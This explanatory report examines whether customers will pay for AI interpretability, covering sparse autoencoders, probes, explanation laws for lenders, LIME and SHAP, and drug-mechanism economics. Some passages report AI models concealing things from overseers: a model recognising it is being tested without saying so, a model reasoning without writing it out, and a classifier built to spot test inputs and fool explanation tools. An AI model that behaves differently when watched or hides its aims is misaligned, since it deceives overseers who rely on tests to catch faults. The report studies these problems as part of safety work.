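# Commercial uses of AI interpretability research

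## What interpretability research produces and who might pay for it

Interpretability research explains the behaviour of AI models by examining their internal workings as well as their outputs. The models are neural networks, programs that turn an input such as a sentence or a stretch of DNA into an output through many layers of simple arithmetic. Engineers choose the training procedure, which then sets millions or billions of numerical weights. People therefore specify how models learn but not what they learn (Barez, Wu and colleagues, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026).

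Interpretability began as academic research. In 2014 two researchers examined an image classifier and found early layers that detected edges and deeper layers that responded to more complex patterns. Between 2016 and 2019 others catalogued what language models encode about grammar. According to Barez and colleagues, safety motivates many of the later studies, whose researchers hope that examining a model's internals will help them detect and control dangerous behaviour that ordinary testing misses. Companies now offer the same methods to software firms, AI developers and biologists. Whether these sales will also pay for the safety work depends on what the methods produce and for whom.

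### Activations, features and neurons

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each layer it computes a list of numbers, called activations, for each token. In a large model, each list has thousands of numbers, none of them labeled.

The natural place to start reading is the neuron, roughly a single entry in the list. In image models, some neurons each stand for one thing, such as the colour red or dog snouts. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), a study from the AI developer Anthropic, reported that such neurons seem rare in large language models. Many neurons in those models respond to several unrelated things, so someone who sees one become active cannot tell which of those things the text contains.

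Their explanation, superposition, is that a model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons. It therefore represents each concept as a direction, meaning a particular pattern across many neurons. A feature is a direction that corresponds to something a person can recognise, such as French text or a mention of a dog. This definition is loose, and Elhage and colleagues tried three without committing to any. A space with *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are *nearly* at right angles grows exponentially with *n*.

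This overlap causes interference, meaning that when one feature is active, the features that overlap with it look slightly active too. Interference matters little if most features are absent most of the time. Elhage and colleagues trained a tiny network to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were nearly always present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, and at 90% it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) suggests that a network may reserve whole neurons for its most important or frequent features and have the others share neurons.

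An even smaller case, which Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through, has three features and two neurons. Point the three directions 120 degrees apart, and suppose they stand for French, contracts and dogs:

French = (1, 0)  
Contracts = (−0.5, 0.87)  
Dogs = (−0.5, −0.87)

An English contract with no dogs in it, at strength 2, produces the activations (−1, 1.73). The first neuron's −1 is ambiguous on its own, because a text about dogs at strength 2 would give the same number, as would a text with contracts and dogs at strength 1 each. Comparing the whole pattern with each direction, by multiplying the matching entries and adding the products, gives −1, 2 and −1. Setting the negative results to zero correctly leaves contracts at strength 2 and nothing else. This recovery is exact whenever only one feature is active. If all three are equally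 active, the directions cancel and the activations are (0, 0), the same as for a text with none of the features, so no method can tell the two texts apart.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

In the toy case the directions are known in advance. In a real model nobody knows them, and the usual tool for finding them is the sparse autoencoder, a small second network that learns to rewrite the model's activations as a few active features out of many thousands. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, give the standard recipe. An encoder takes the activations *x* and computes a strength for each feature *i*:

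fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

Here eᵢ is a list of weights that the encoder compares with the activations, just as in the toy case, bᵢ shifts the threshold, and ReLU sets negative results to zero. A decoder then tries to rebuild the activations from the strengths:

x̂ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each dᵢ is the direction of one feature, and c is a constant. Training adjusts all of these numbers to make the following loss as small as possible, on average, over a great many inputs:

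loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁‖d₁‖ + f₂‖d₂‖ + … + fₙ‖dₙ‖)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on every active feature, and λ sets its size. The penalty is necessary because different sets of strengths can rebuild the same activations. For the English contract, the strengths (0, 2, 0) rebuild the activations exactly, but so do (1, 3, 1), because equal amounts of the three directions cancel out. With λ at 0.1, the penalty is 0.2 for the first set and 0.5 for the second, so training favours the first, which uses a single feature. The penalty also means that an autoencoder of this type tends to understate how strongly a feature is present. In this example, reducing the strength from 2 to 1.95 lowers the loss from 0.2 to 0.1975.

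Templeton and colleagues trained three sparse autoencoders, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a model that Anthropic was selling at the time. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on any token. An autoencoder's full set of features is called its feature dictionary. The features have no names at first, so a person or another language model has to read the passages that activate a feature most strongly and say what they have in common. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and images, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. Others responded to errors in code or to sarcasm.

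These dictionaries have large gaps. The rebuilt activations accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the originals, leaving up to 35% unexplained. About 65% of the features in the largest dictionary were never active in a sample of ten million tokens. Shi and colleagues report that on several common evaluations, autoencoders whose directions have barely moved from their random starting points score close to fully trained ones. A good score on those evaluations is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the concepts the model uses.

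Buyers don't always need to train their own dictionaries. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) describes Gemma Scope 2, a free collection that Google has released for its Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Newer tools don't use dictionaries. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe activations in plain text and another to rebuild the activations from the description.

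Probes and steering are simpler products that matter just as much commercially. A probe is a small classifier that uses a model's activations to detect one property, such as whether a user is asking for something harmful. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, it is trained on labelled examples of that property. Steering changes a model's behaviour by altering its activations while it runs. Templeton and colleagues steered a model by turning individual features up or down, and its output shifted as the features' labels suggested.

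### The kinds of buyer

Regulated firms have the most obvious reason to want explanations. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in April 2025 that being unable to see inside AI models is a legal obstacle to using them for mortgage assessments, because the law requires lenders to be able to explain their decisions.

Companies that deploy language models in their own products want fewer embarrassing failures and lower bills. In *Goodfire raises $7M seed*, Deng (2024) pitched Goodfire's tools to these companies as a way to find faults, control outputs more finely and retrain models for less money. Goodfire is now the best-funded company in the field. Deng cited a McKinsey survey in which 44% of business leaders had experienced at least one bad consequence of unintended model behaviour. However, a company that rents a model through an online interface normally cannot see the model's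 activations, so it can use these tools only if it runs an open model itself or if the model's owner builds them in.

Model builders, who train or adapt their own models, have full access to them. Their problem is finding which training data caused unwanted behaviour. In September 2026, Ai2, a research institute that publishes its models and training data, described how Goodfire had used them to trace unwanted behaviour to individual training examples and to test fixes.

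Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general models, have the same problem at a larger scale and more at stake. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, named Goodfire as one of four outside organisations that would examine its models from inside the company. According to the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Goodfire is to work on monitoring training runs, debugging and alignment, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

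Drug and materials firms want to understand the patterns behind their models' predictions. The models predict the behaviour of proteins or DNA well, but people often cannot make sense of these patterns, which may be worth more than the predictions. Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* (February 2026) names the Arc Institute and the Mayo Clinic among the company's partners. It also reports a new class of biomarkers for Alzheimer's disease, which Goodfire's researchers found by examining a model built by the company Prima Mente. Researchers have also trained sparse autoencoders on antibody models, as in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Antibody Language Models Using SAEs* (2025).

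### The optimistic argument and the worry

With this many possible customers, some people expect the market to do much of the work of making AI safe. Goodfire comes close to saying so: its customers want "the ability to reliably design, edit, and debug models" before they trust them with important work, and the company presents the same tools as its route to safe AI. Set out as steps, the argument runs:

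1. Customers want AI models that behave reliably.
2. Making a model reliable requires understanding how it works inside.
3. So customers will pay for that understanding.
4. The same understanding makes models safer, so the market will fund safety along the way.

Few would dispute that customers want reliable models, but it is much less certain that reliability requires understanding how a model works inside. A firm with an unreliable model can test it more, reword its instructions, have a second model check the answers, or wait a few months for a better one, all without looking inside. Goodfire says it halved one language model's hallucinations (invented facts) with training that drew on interpretability. If so, understanding can help, but showing that customers need it would require a comparison with what the same money and effort could have achieved by ordinary means.

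It is also uncertain whether understanding a model makes it safer. Barez and colleagues treat this as the central question of their survey and find it unclear whether current methods are good enough to deal with the failures that behavioural tests miss.

The worry about commercial funding is that companies could spend a great deal on interpretability but very little on finding faults that customers can't see. If a shop's chatbot invents a refund policy, somebody complains, and the shop has a reason to pay for a repair. The safety-critical goals of interpretability concern faults that a model may conceal, above all hidden aims or reasoning in a model that behaves well in every test. Customers don't complain about such a model, so complaints give companies no reason to pay for research that could detect the problem.

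Limited concealment already occurs in practice. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found cases where the model's activations showed that it believed it was being tested, although it never said so in its output. The reasoning that models write before answering may also become a less reliable guide to how they reach their answers. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and gives this as a reason to monitor activations directly.

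An optimist can answer that concealed faults eventually surface, and that the developer then becomes a customer. Something like this seems to have happened at OpenAI. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI's leaders spoke several times with Goodfire in the summer of 2026, while staff were trying to understand how the company's AI had caused security breaches. But those talks came after the breaches. The optimistic argument needs buyers who will pay to look for a hidden fault before it has hurt anyone, and frontier developers are the only buyers on the list with an evident reason to do so.

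### Three tests for a commercial use

These arguments are too general to settle much, because a method's value can vary greatly between buyers. It is better to assess each use separately, asking whether it beats the cheapest alternative, whether anyone pays for it, and whether the same work would help find models with hidden aims.

Interpretability methods often compete with very cheap alternatives, such as a better prompt, a keyword filter, or an LLM judge (a language model instructed to grade text). A vendor's method can work and still lose to any of these. Research teams have become stricter with themselves on this point. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Smith and colleagues (2025) announced that their team at Google DeepMind had turned away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer whole models, towards problems it could try to solve directly while measuring progress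 by experiment. Lindsey describes a similar turn at Anthropic over the past year, towards work that should affect safety within about 18 months.

Whether customers pay for interpretability research is harder to establish than the announcements suggest. Investment shows that investors expect customers, and a named partnership may involve no fee. The work with Ai2's materials traced a fault in a model whose owner gives everything away, which shows that the research is useful but not what anyone would pay for it. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's arrangement with OpenAI looks a lot like contract work. If he is right, it counts as a sale, though he is partly questioning how independent the assessment will be.

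A feature with a promising label is weak evidence that a model has hidden aims. Templeton and colleagues found features for deception and power-seeking in Claude 3 Sonnet, but warned that knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different things. Researchers get better evidence by deliberately training a model to misbehave, then testing whether investigators with a given tool can work out what is wrong with it. On one benchmark of this kind, AI agents equipped with the text-producing autoencoders of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did better than agents without them. Many saleable products would not help find hidden aims. For example, a probe that finds personal data in chat logs is trained on thousands of labelled examples, and nobody has a comparable collection of real models that successfully hid their aims.

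## Selling explanations of automated decisions to banks and other regulated firms

Companies were selling explanations of AI decisions several years before anyone trained a sparse autoencoder on a large language model. In 2017 DARPA, the US military's research agency, began a programme on "explainable AI". At the time, lenders were starting to replace their old credit formulas with machine learning, and European firms had a year left to prepare for a new data-protection law. Start-ups soon followed, expecting demand from the kind of firms Amodei describes, which must explain a decision before they may automate it. Their record is the earliest evidence on whether regulation makes customers pay to understand models.

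### What the law requires firms to explain

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a US lender that refuses credit must give the applicant the main reasons or say that the applicant can ask for them. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, publishes the official commentary on the regulation. Its *Comment for 1002.9* requires the reasons to describe the factors the lender "actually considered or scored", even if they seem odd. If the age of the applicant's car lowered the score, the notice must list it. But the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted, so "length of residence" is enough. According to the commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

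Lenders can choose their own method for picking the reasons. The commentary accepts, for example, comparing the applicant's points on each factor with the average for all applicants and reporting the largest shortfalls. Suppose an applicant gets 20 points for income, where the average is 35, and 10 points for debt, where the average is 40. The shortfalls are 15 and 30, so debt comes first. A traditional scorecard adds up points, so a clerk could do this by hand. It is harder with a machine learning model because the effect of one factor can depend on the others, so no factor has points of its own.

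In 2022 the CFPB issued a circular warning lenders not to use complex algorithms that left them unable to give specific and accurate reasons for adverse decisions, as the ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB to lenders* (2022) reported. The circular gave vendors of explanations a strong selling point. The agency withdrew it on 12 May 2025, according to the CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance*. It was one of 67 guidance documents withdrawn that day, and according to NCLC's *Federal Agency Interpretation*, the agency did not dispute the content of any of them in its notice. Lenders must still give reasons because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B require them.

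Three amendments to Regulation B took effect on 21 July 2026, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. None concerns the reasons given for refusing credit. The most important one removes liability for disparate impact, which occurs when a seemingly neutral policy harms a protected group more than others. Civil-rights and community groups sued in October, as Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026) announced. The plaintiffs in an earlier suit, the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), include SolasAI, which sells software for testing models for discrimination and could lose customers who buy it because of the disparate-impact rule.

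Banks also have to manage the risk that their models are wrong. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced the standard 2011 text and is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The new text, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, mentions "interpretability measures" once, as one option for checking a model's design, alongside benchmarking against other models. Supervisors will not criticize a bank merely for ignoring the guidance, though they can still act against unsafe practices. The guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI, and therefore most uses of language models.

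The OCC (2026), the agency that supervises national banks, published a framework in November for its examiners to use when reviewing banks' use of AI. The framework covers credit decisions, among other uses, and calls AI "Super Intelligence", following a recent executive order. It sets no supervisory expectations for banks, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). The campaign group Better Markets objected that the framework does nothing about models that reject creditworthy people without a clear reason, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026).

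From 1 January 2027, banks in Colorado will have to disclose their use of AI in decisions that affect customers, show people the data behind a refusal and let them correct mistakes, according to Crosman's *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (2026). The state's rules for implementing the law also cover loan servicing and debt collection, PYMNTS reported this month in *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026).

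European law goes further than US federal law. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. An Austrian phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by the company Dun & Bradstreet. In *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, ruled that the company must describe the procedure it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how, and that handing over the algorithm is not enough. The court suggested telling people how far a change in their data would have changed the result. A firm that claims trade secrecy must show the material to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see. Addleshaw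 Goddard (2026) reported that a proposal to amend the GDPR was still stuck in July 2026, with EU governments disagreeing about its content.

The *EU AI Act* adds a second right. It treats the assessment of loan applications as a high-risk use (Euronews, 2025). Under Article 86, an applicant significantly harmed by a decision based on that assessment can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

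It is unclear whether anyone can use this right yet. A 2026 amendment postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Article 86 is not among the postponed provisions listed in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, so on paper it has applied since 2 August 2026. But the list does include the rules that decide which systems are high-risk, so a lender could argue that no system yet counts as high-risk and that the right does not yet apply to any. Relying on that argument would be unwise, since the GDPR right already applies to many of the same decisions.

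All these laws concern the facts about an applicant and how they affected the result. None requires a lender to examine a model's activations. A method that only feeds the model inputs and records its outputs can in principle satisfy all of them, and the two methods that came to dominate the market work this way.

### How LIME and SHAP find reasons

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016 in *"Why Should I Trust You?"*, approximates a complicated model near one case with a simple formula. For a refused loan applicant it works like this:

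1. Make several thousand copies of the application with the income, debt and other entries altered at random.
2. Run the model on every copy and record the score.
3. Give more weight to the copies that most resemble the real application.
4. Fit a weighted sum of a few factors to the scores.
5. Report the factors with the largest weights as the reasons.

Step 4 looks for the simple formula *g* that best matches the model *f* on the altered copies *z*, where π(z) is the closeness of a copy to the original:

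loss = Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))² + a penalty for using many factors

Ribeiro and colleagues showed that LIME's explanations could expose a bad model. They deliberately trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies using photographs in which only the wolves stood in snow. Of 27 graduate students, 10 said they trusted the classifier before seeing any explanations, but only 3 did after LIME highlighted the snow in the background.

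*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which borrows from game theory. In 1953, Lloyd Shapley worked out how to divide the proceeds of a joint project fairly among the participants. SHAP treats the factors in a decision as the participants and the model's score as the proceeds.

Take an applicant with a low income and high debt. The model's refusal score is 0.10 with neither factor, 0.20 with the low income alone, 0.30 with the high debt alone and 0.60 with both. The score has risen by 0.50, and the question is how much of the rise to put down to each factor. The answer depends on which one comes first, so Shapley's method averages over the possible orders:

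| Order | Added by income | Added by debt |
|---|---|---|
| Income, then debt | 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10 | 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40 |
| Debt, then income | 0.60 − 0.30 = 0.30 | 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20 |
| Average | 0.20 | 0.30 |

The two averages sum to 0.50, as Shapley values always do, so the explanation accounts for the whole change. On a refusal notice, debt would come first and income second. For *n* factors the general formula is:

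φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set *S* of the other factors, and v(S) is the score when only the factors in *S* are present. The first bracket is the share of all orderings of the factors in which exactly the factors in *S* come before factor *i*.

With 20 factors there are more than a million sets to try, so SHAP usually estimates the values from a sample of sets. Lundberg and colleagues later found a fast exact method for models built from decision trees, which are common in lending. A model also can't run with a factor such as income left blank, so SHAP fills it in with values from other applicants. The choice of those applicants changes the explanation. For example, someone's debt may look high compared with all applicants but ordinary compared with those who were refused.

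On a scorecard that only adds up points, SHAP with all applicants as the comparison group gives the same shortfalls that the CFPB's commentary describes, 15 for income and 30 for debt in the earlier example. A lender with a scorecard therefore gains nothing from SHAP, which is useful only if a more complicated model predicts defaults better. Cynthia Rudin of Duke University has argued since 2019 that more complicated models often don't predict better for decisions like these. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a contest for explaining opaque models on its lending data. Rudin's team instead submitted a model simple enough to read directly, which was about as accurate as the opaque ones.

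### How the explanations failed

Trouble appeared first in image models. Saliency maps colour the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered most to a classifier, and many of them use the network's internal gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each pixel. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, from 2018, Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer. A map that explains the network should fall apart when the network does. Some methods passed, but the maps from others, such as guided backpropagation, barely changed. They were mostly tracing edges in the picture, which would have looked convincing to a customer. (Adebayo went on to co-found Guide Labs, which builds models meant to be interpretable from the start.)

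Binder and colleagues replied in 2023 that the test is flawed. Maps made of noise can score well on it, and randomising only the upper layers leaves much of the network's processing intact, so a good map may rightly stay the same. Their criticism weakens the test as a way of ranking methods, but it doesn't justify trusting a map that looks the same after the whole network has been randomised.

LIME and SHAP are open to deliberate fraud. Both rely on altered copies of a case, which often look unlike any real application, such as one from a 19-year-old with thirty years of employment. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues built a classifier that first predicted whether an input was real. It decided real cases in a German credit data set by gender alone and artificial ones by a harmless factor, the size of repayments relative to income. LIME reported the harmless factor.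 SHAP was harder to fool but still vulnerable. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja showed in 2021 that more realistic copies make this deception much harder. An auditor can also skip the explanations and compare refusal rates for real male and female applicants.

The fraud also matters outside lending. A black-box method cannot be trusted on a model that recognises when it is being tested, as Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes did. Such explanations are therefore a poor tool for finding hidden goals, whether or not they are useful to banks.

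Explanation methods can disagree even about an honest model. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, most of whom had met conflicting explanations in their daily work. They had no principled way of choosing between them, and some used the method they knew best. In the loan example, removing each factor in turn from the full application gives 0.30 for income and 0.40 for debt, adding each in turn to an empty application gives 0.10 and 0.20, and Shapley's method gives 0.20 and 0.30. All three calculations are correct, but they answer different questions. Later in 2022, Han and colleagues described the problem more generally. Eight popular methods all fit a simple function to the model, but they use different neighbourhoods and measures of error, and no method can be best for every neighbourhood.

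A buyer should therefore first decide which question the explanation must answer. The European court suggested explaining how different data would have changed the result, which SHAP does not measure. Subtracting income's SHAP value of 0.20 from the score of 0.60 suggests that a normal income would lower the score to 0.40, but the model gives 0.30. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2024) proved that SHAP and similar methods can do no better than guessing on questions of this sort. Changing the income and running the model again gives the right answer and takes very little computation.

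The evidence is more favorable for US refusal notices. In 2022, the research group FinRegLab and academics at Stanford tested tools from seven companies, including Arthur, Fiddler, SolasAI and Zest AI, on credit models. Some tools identified factors that drove the refusals, although none was best at every task. The legal standard is undemanding, and a decent tool can probably meet it.

Explanations were seldom meant mainly for the people refused credit. Bhatt and colleagues interviewed about fifty people at about thirty organisations for *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2020) and found that most of the explanations in use went to the engineers who had built the model, to help them debug it. Explanation tools sold for debugging compete with every other debugging tool, and the duty to explain decisions does little to keep their price up.

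### What became of the vendors

Start-ups had trouble charging for explanations from the beginning because LIME and SHAP are free software. Amazon built SHAP into its machine-learning platform in December 2020, and IBM and Microsoft released free toolkits of their own. The start-ups turned to selling monitoring software, which tracks a model in use and sends an alert when the model's inputs drift or its accuracy falls. Explanations became one feature among several. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, the start-ups shifted again, to language models.

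| Company | Founded | Larger funding rounds | Product for language models | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiddler | 2018 | $32M (2021), $18.6M (2024) | Small models that score prompts and answers | Independent at its 2024 round |
| Arthur | 2018 | $42M (2022) | A filter between users and the model | Released its core engine as open source in 2025 |
| TruEra | 2019 | $25M (2022) | Automated grading of answers | Snowflake bought its platform in 2024 |
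| WhyLabs | 2019 | $10M (2021) | Measurements of prompts and answers | Closed in 2025, then appeared on a list of Apple's acquisitions |
| Arize | 2020 | $38M (2022), $70M (2025) | Records of each step, graded by LLM judges | Independent at its 2025 round |

As announced, these products work on a language model's input and output text. Arthur launched its filter in May 2023 and called it a firewall for language models. Snowflake, a data-storage company, presented its purchase of TruEra in May 2024 as a way to evaluate and monitor language-model applications. None of this requires the model's activations, which most customers could not have supplied because they rented their models.

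TruEra shows the change most clearly. It had perhaps the best claim of any vendor to sell explanations of a model's internals, because its founders came from academic research on explanation and its free library, TruLens, could originally measure how much a unit inside a neural network influenced the output. From 2023 the company instead promoted a different version of TruLens, which mainly uses a language model to judge whether an answer is relevant and whether the source documents support it.

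MarketsandMarkets, a firm that sells market forecasts, valued the explainable AI market at $6.2 billion in 2023 and predicted it would reach $16.2 billion by 2028. But the funding rounds in the table total only about $236 million over four years, and one of the five companies closed. Funding isn't revenue, but it would be strange for investors to put so little into the specialists in a market that large. The forecast probably includes a lot of software that customers bought for other reasons.

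Explanations have sold better as part of a larger product. Zest AI builds credit models for lenders and includes the reasons for refusing an applicant. Its researchers published a method related to the Shapley method for producing those reasons. In December 2024 the company raised $200 million, nearly as much as all the rounds in the table combined. Its customers buy the models to reduce loan defaults. They need the explanations to use the models legally, but presumably wouldn't pay much for them alone.

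Language models could give lenders a new reason to use interpretability tools. A lender that uses a language model to read whole applications, including letters and bank statements, must still tell applicants which factors it actually considered. The model can produce plausible reasons when asked, but they may not be the ones that affected its decision. A simple check is to delete passages and run the model again, but this may miss a cue that is spread across the file, such as hints of the applicant's ethnicity. A probe on the model's internal activations might detect such a cue. But US guidance on model risk excludes these systems, and the examiners' framework that covers them sets no expectations, so a bank has little regulatory reason to buy a probe.

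## Whether drug buyers pay to know how a medicine works

A drug company can sell a medicine without knowing why it works, whereas a US lender must give a reason for refusing a loan. Doctors prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder and paracetamol for pain for decades while researchers disagreed about how they worked. Yet drug companies spend a lot of money studying how diseases and drugs work, so they must expect a return. Their experience gives some idea of when people will pay for an explanation rather than settle for a product that works.

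### What US regulators require

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines in the US, requires evidence that a drug is safe and effective. The Federal Register's *Requirements on Content and Format of Labeling* (2006) bars a company from even implying a use for which it lacks "substantial evidence of effectiveness". Companies do not generally have to know how a drug works. *Non-clinical studies required for new drug development*, a review of the research done before human trials, notes that the FDA has approved many drugs whose mechanism or target is unknown.

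The label describes the mechanism under heading 12.1, long after the uses, doses and warnings. The summary at the front, the part a busy doctor is most likely to read, has no heading for it. In the webinar *The Ins and Outs Of Presenting Clinical Pharmacology Information*, Tran, an FDA labelling specialist, told companies to describe the established mechanism and not to speculate about untested ones. If nobody knows how the drug works, the company must state that on the label. For older drugs, US regulations (published online in the eCFR) require "a statement about the lack of information".

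### How many medicines lack an explanation

A drug's target is the molecule it acts on, usually a protein. Its mechanism is the whole chain of events from that action to the effect on the patient, so researchers can know the target without knowing the mechanism.

Gregori-Puigjané, Setola and colleagues (2012), in *Identifying mechanism-of-action targets for drugs and probes*, found that only about 1% of approved drugs had no plausible target. Two influential reviews had suggested far higher figures. One put the share at 7%, and the other could not assign a target to about 18%. The team began with 1,382 approved drugs in a public database, which listed no main target for 127. They set aside 49 of these, such as skin treatments and diagnostic agents, and compared the chemical structures of the other 78 with compounds that act on more than 2,500 known targets. When a close resemblance suggested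 a target, they looked for it in the literature. In most cases somebody had already published a plausible target that was missing from the database. After these searches and an update to the database, 13 drugs still had no plausible target.

The share of drugs without a known *mechanism* must be higher, because finding a target does not establish how a drug works, as Gregori-Puigjané and colleagues warn. They also failed to find a reasonable target for metformin, a diabetes drug that is among the most prescribed in the world. Accepted explanations can also be wrong. The team found that benzquinamide, a nausea drug, binds to dopamine receptors, an accepted target for treating nausea. The standard account was that it acted on histamine and muscarinic receptors, but the team found no direct evidence for this in the literature and almost no effect on those receptors in the laboratory.

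### Whether knowing the target helps to find a drug

To find a drug, developers usually either test many compounds on cells, tissues or animals and keep those that have the desired effect, or choose a target and look for a compound that acts on it. Swinney and Anthony (2011), in *How were new medicines discovered?*, traced the origins of the 259 new drugs that the FDA approved between 1999 and 2008. Of these, 75 were the first to work by a new mechanism, and 50 of the 75 were small molecules, meaning conventional chemical drugs. Developers had found 28 of the 50 by their effect and 17 by starting from a target, although the industry focused mostly on targets at the time. For 9 of the 28, the molecular mechanism was still unknown in 2011.

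The pattern was the opposite for "follower" drugs, which use a mechanism that an earlier drug has already shown to work. Developers found 83 of those by starting from a target and 30 by looking for an effect. Once a mechanism is proven, competitors can aim at it directly.

Over a longer period, starting from a target also looks better for finding drugs with new mechanisms. From 1999 to 2013 the FDA approved 113 first-of-their-kind drugs, and 78 came from work that began with a target. The 78 include 33 biologics, such as antibodies, but target-based work leads even among small molecules, by 45 to 33. All but four of the drugs found without a target originated before about 1985, when the techniques for target-based work were only arriving. The earlier count probably ended before those techniques had produced many approved drugs.

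Neither count shows that mechanisms are unimportant. Swinney and Anthony suggested that many drugs fail because developers choose a target without understanding well enough how acting on it would help the patient.

### What better evidence is worth to a developer

Only about one in ten drugs that enter human trials reaches the market, so evidence that helps identify likely successes could be very valuable. The best-studied evidence of this kind is genetic. If people with a particular variant of a gene get a disease more often, the gene probably helps cause the disease, and a drug that acts on the gene's protein is more likely to help.

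Minikel, Painter and colleagues (2024), in *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success*, measured how much more often drug programmes succeed when genetic evidence links the target to the disease. They checked 29,476 pairs of a target and a disease from a commercial database of drug programmes against known links between genes and diseases. About 7% of the pairs had genetic support, and these were 2.6 times as likely as the others to get from phase I, the first human trials, to launch. The ratio was 3.7 when the evidence came from diseases caused by a single gene, and it rose with researchers' confidence that they had identified the right gene. The size of the gene's effect on the disease made no significant difference. *Genetic factors associated with reasons for clinical trial stoppage* also reports that trials that stopped early were less likely to have genetic support,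 with an odds ratio of 0.73.

The main weakness of these studies is that they are retrospective. Most of the genetic evidence emerged after the drug programmes had begun. *Mendelian randomization as a tool to inform drug development using human genetics* points out that it is therefore unclear how much a developer would gain by using genetic evidence to choose targets in advance.

A simple calculation shows why developers might care anyway. If a programme costs *C*, has a probability *p* of reaching the market and would then earn *V*, its expected profit is:

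expected profit = p · V − C

*Priority index*, a paper on a database of genetic targets, puts average spending at about $1.4 billion per approved drug. If one programme in ten succeeds, that is $140 million per programme. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an approved drug earns $2 billion. If 7% of programmes have genetic support and succeed 2.6 times as often as the rest, an overall success rate of 10% implies rates of about 23% with genetic support and 9% without it.

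| | No genetic support | Genetic support |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of reaching the market | 9% | 23% |
| Expected earnings | $180M | $460M |
| Cost of the programme | $140M | $140M |
| Expected profit | $40M | $320M |
| Average cost per approved drug | $1.6B | $0.6B |

A developer that can afford only one of two otherwise similar programmes gains $280 million on average by picking the one with genetic support. If it could afford both, it would run both, since each is profitable on average. The genetic evidence would then be worth nothing, because it wouldn't change the decision.

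The figures overstate the gain from genetics, because programmes that fail less often reach the expensive late trials more often and so cost more. But the conclusion holds under much more pessimistic assumptions. If choosing targets by genetics raised the chance of success only from 9% to 13%, the gain would be $80 million per programme. IQVIA's *Enhancing the efficiency of pharma R&D*, a consultancy report, also finds that success rates typically affect the cost of each approved product more than anything else a company can improve.

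AstraZeneca is the best-known company to have acted on this kind of reasoning. Its *Lessons learned from the fate of AstraZeneca's drug pipeline* (2014) reviewed its small-molecule projects from 2005 to 2010, when its productivity was below the industry average. From 2011 the company judged projects by whether they had the right target, tissue, safety, patient and commercial potential. *Impact of a five-dimensional framework on R&D productivity at AstraZeneca* (Morgan and colleagues, 2018) described the results. The share of drug candidates that completed phase III, the last and largest trials before approval, rose from 4% in 2005–2010 to 19% in 2012–2016, according to BioCentury's *AstraZeneca says 5R framework increased productivity* (2018).

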